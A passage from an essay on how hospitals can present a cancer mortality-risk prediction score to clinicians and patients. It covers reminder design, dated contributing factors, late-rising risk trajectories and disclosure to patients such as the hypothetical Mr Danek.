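A reasonable design sends the clinician a reminder without the predicted risk and puts the risk and its contributing factors one click away. The factors should be dated so that the clinician can check them against the chart, and phrases from notes should appear separately from test results and diagnoses. The page should state that the absence of a flag does not mean that a patient's risk is low. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* identified a group of patients whose predicted risk rose only close to death. These patients were less likely to receive recommended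 end-of-life care, and a reminder based on the score would come too late for many of them.

Where access rules allow it, hospitals should keep the score and factor list out of the patient's online record until a clinician has spoken to the patient. Clinics should still tell patients in general terms that software prompts these conversations, since the patients Hildebrand and colleagues interviewed wanted to know. If Mr Danek asks why his doctor is worried, the doctor can talk about the spread to his liver, his weight and his two stays in hospital, and ask how much more he wants to hear.
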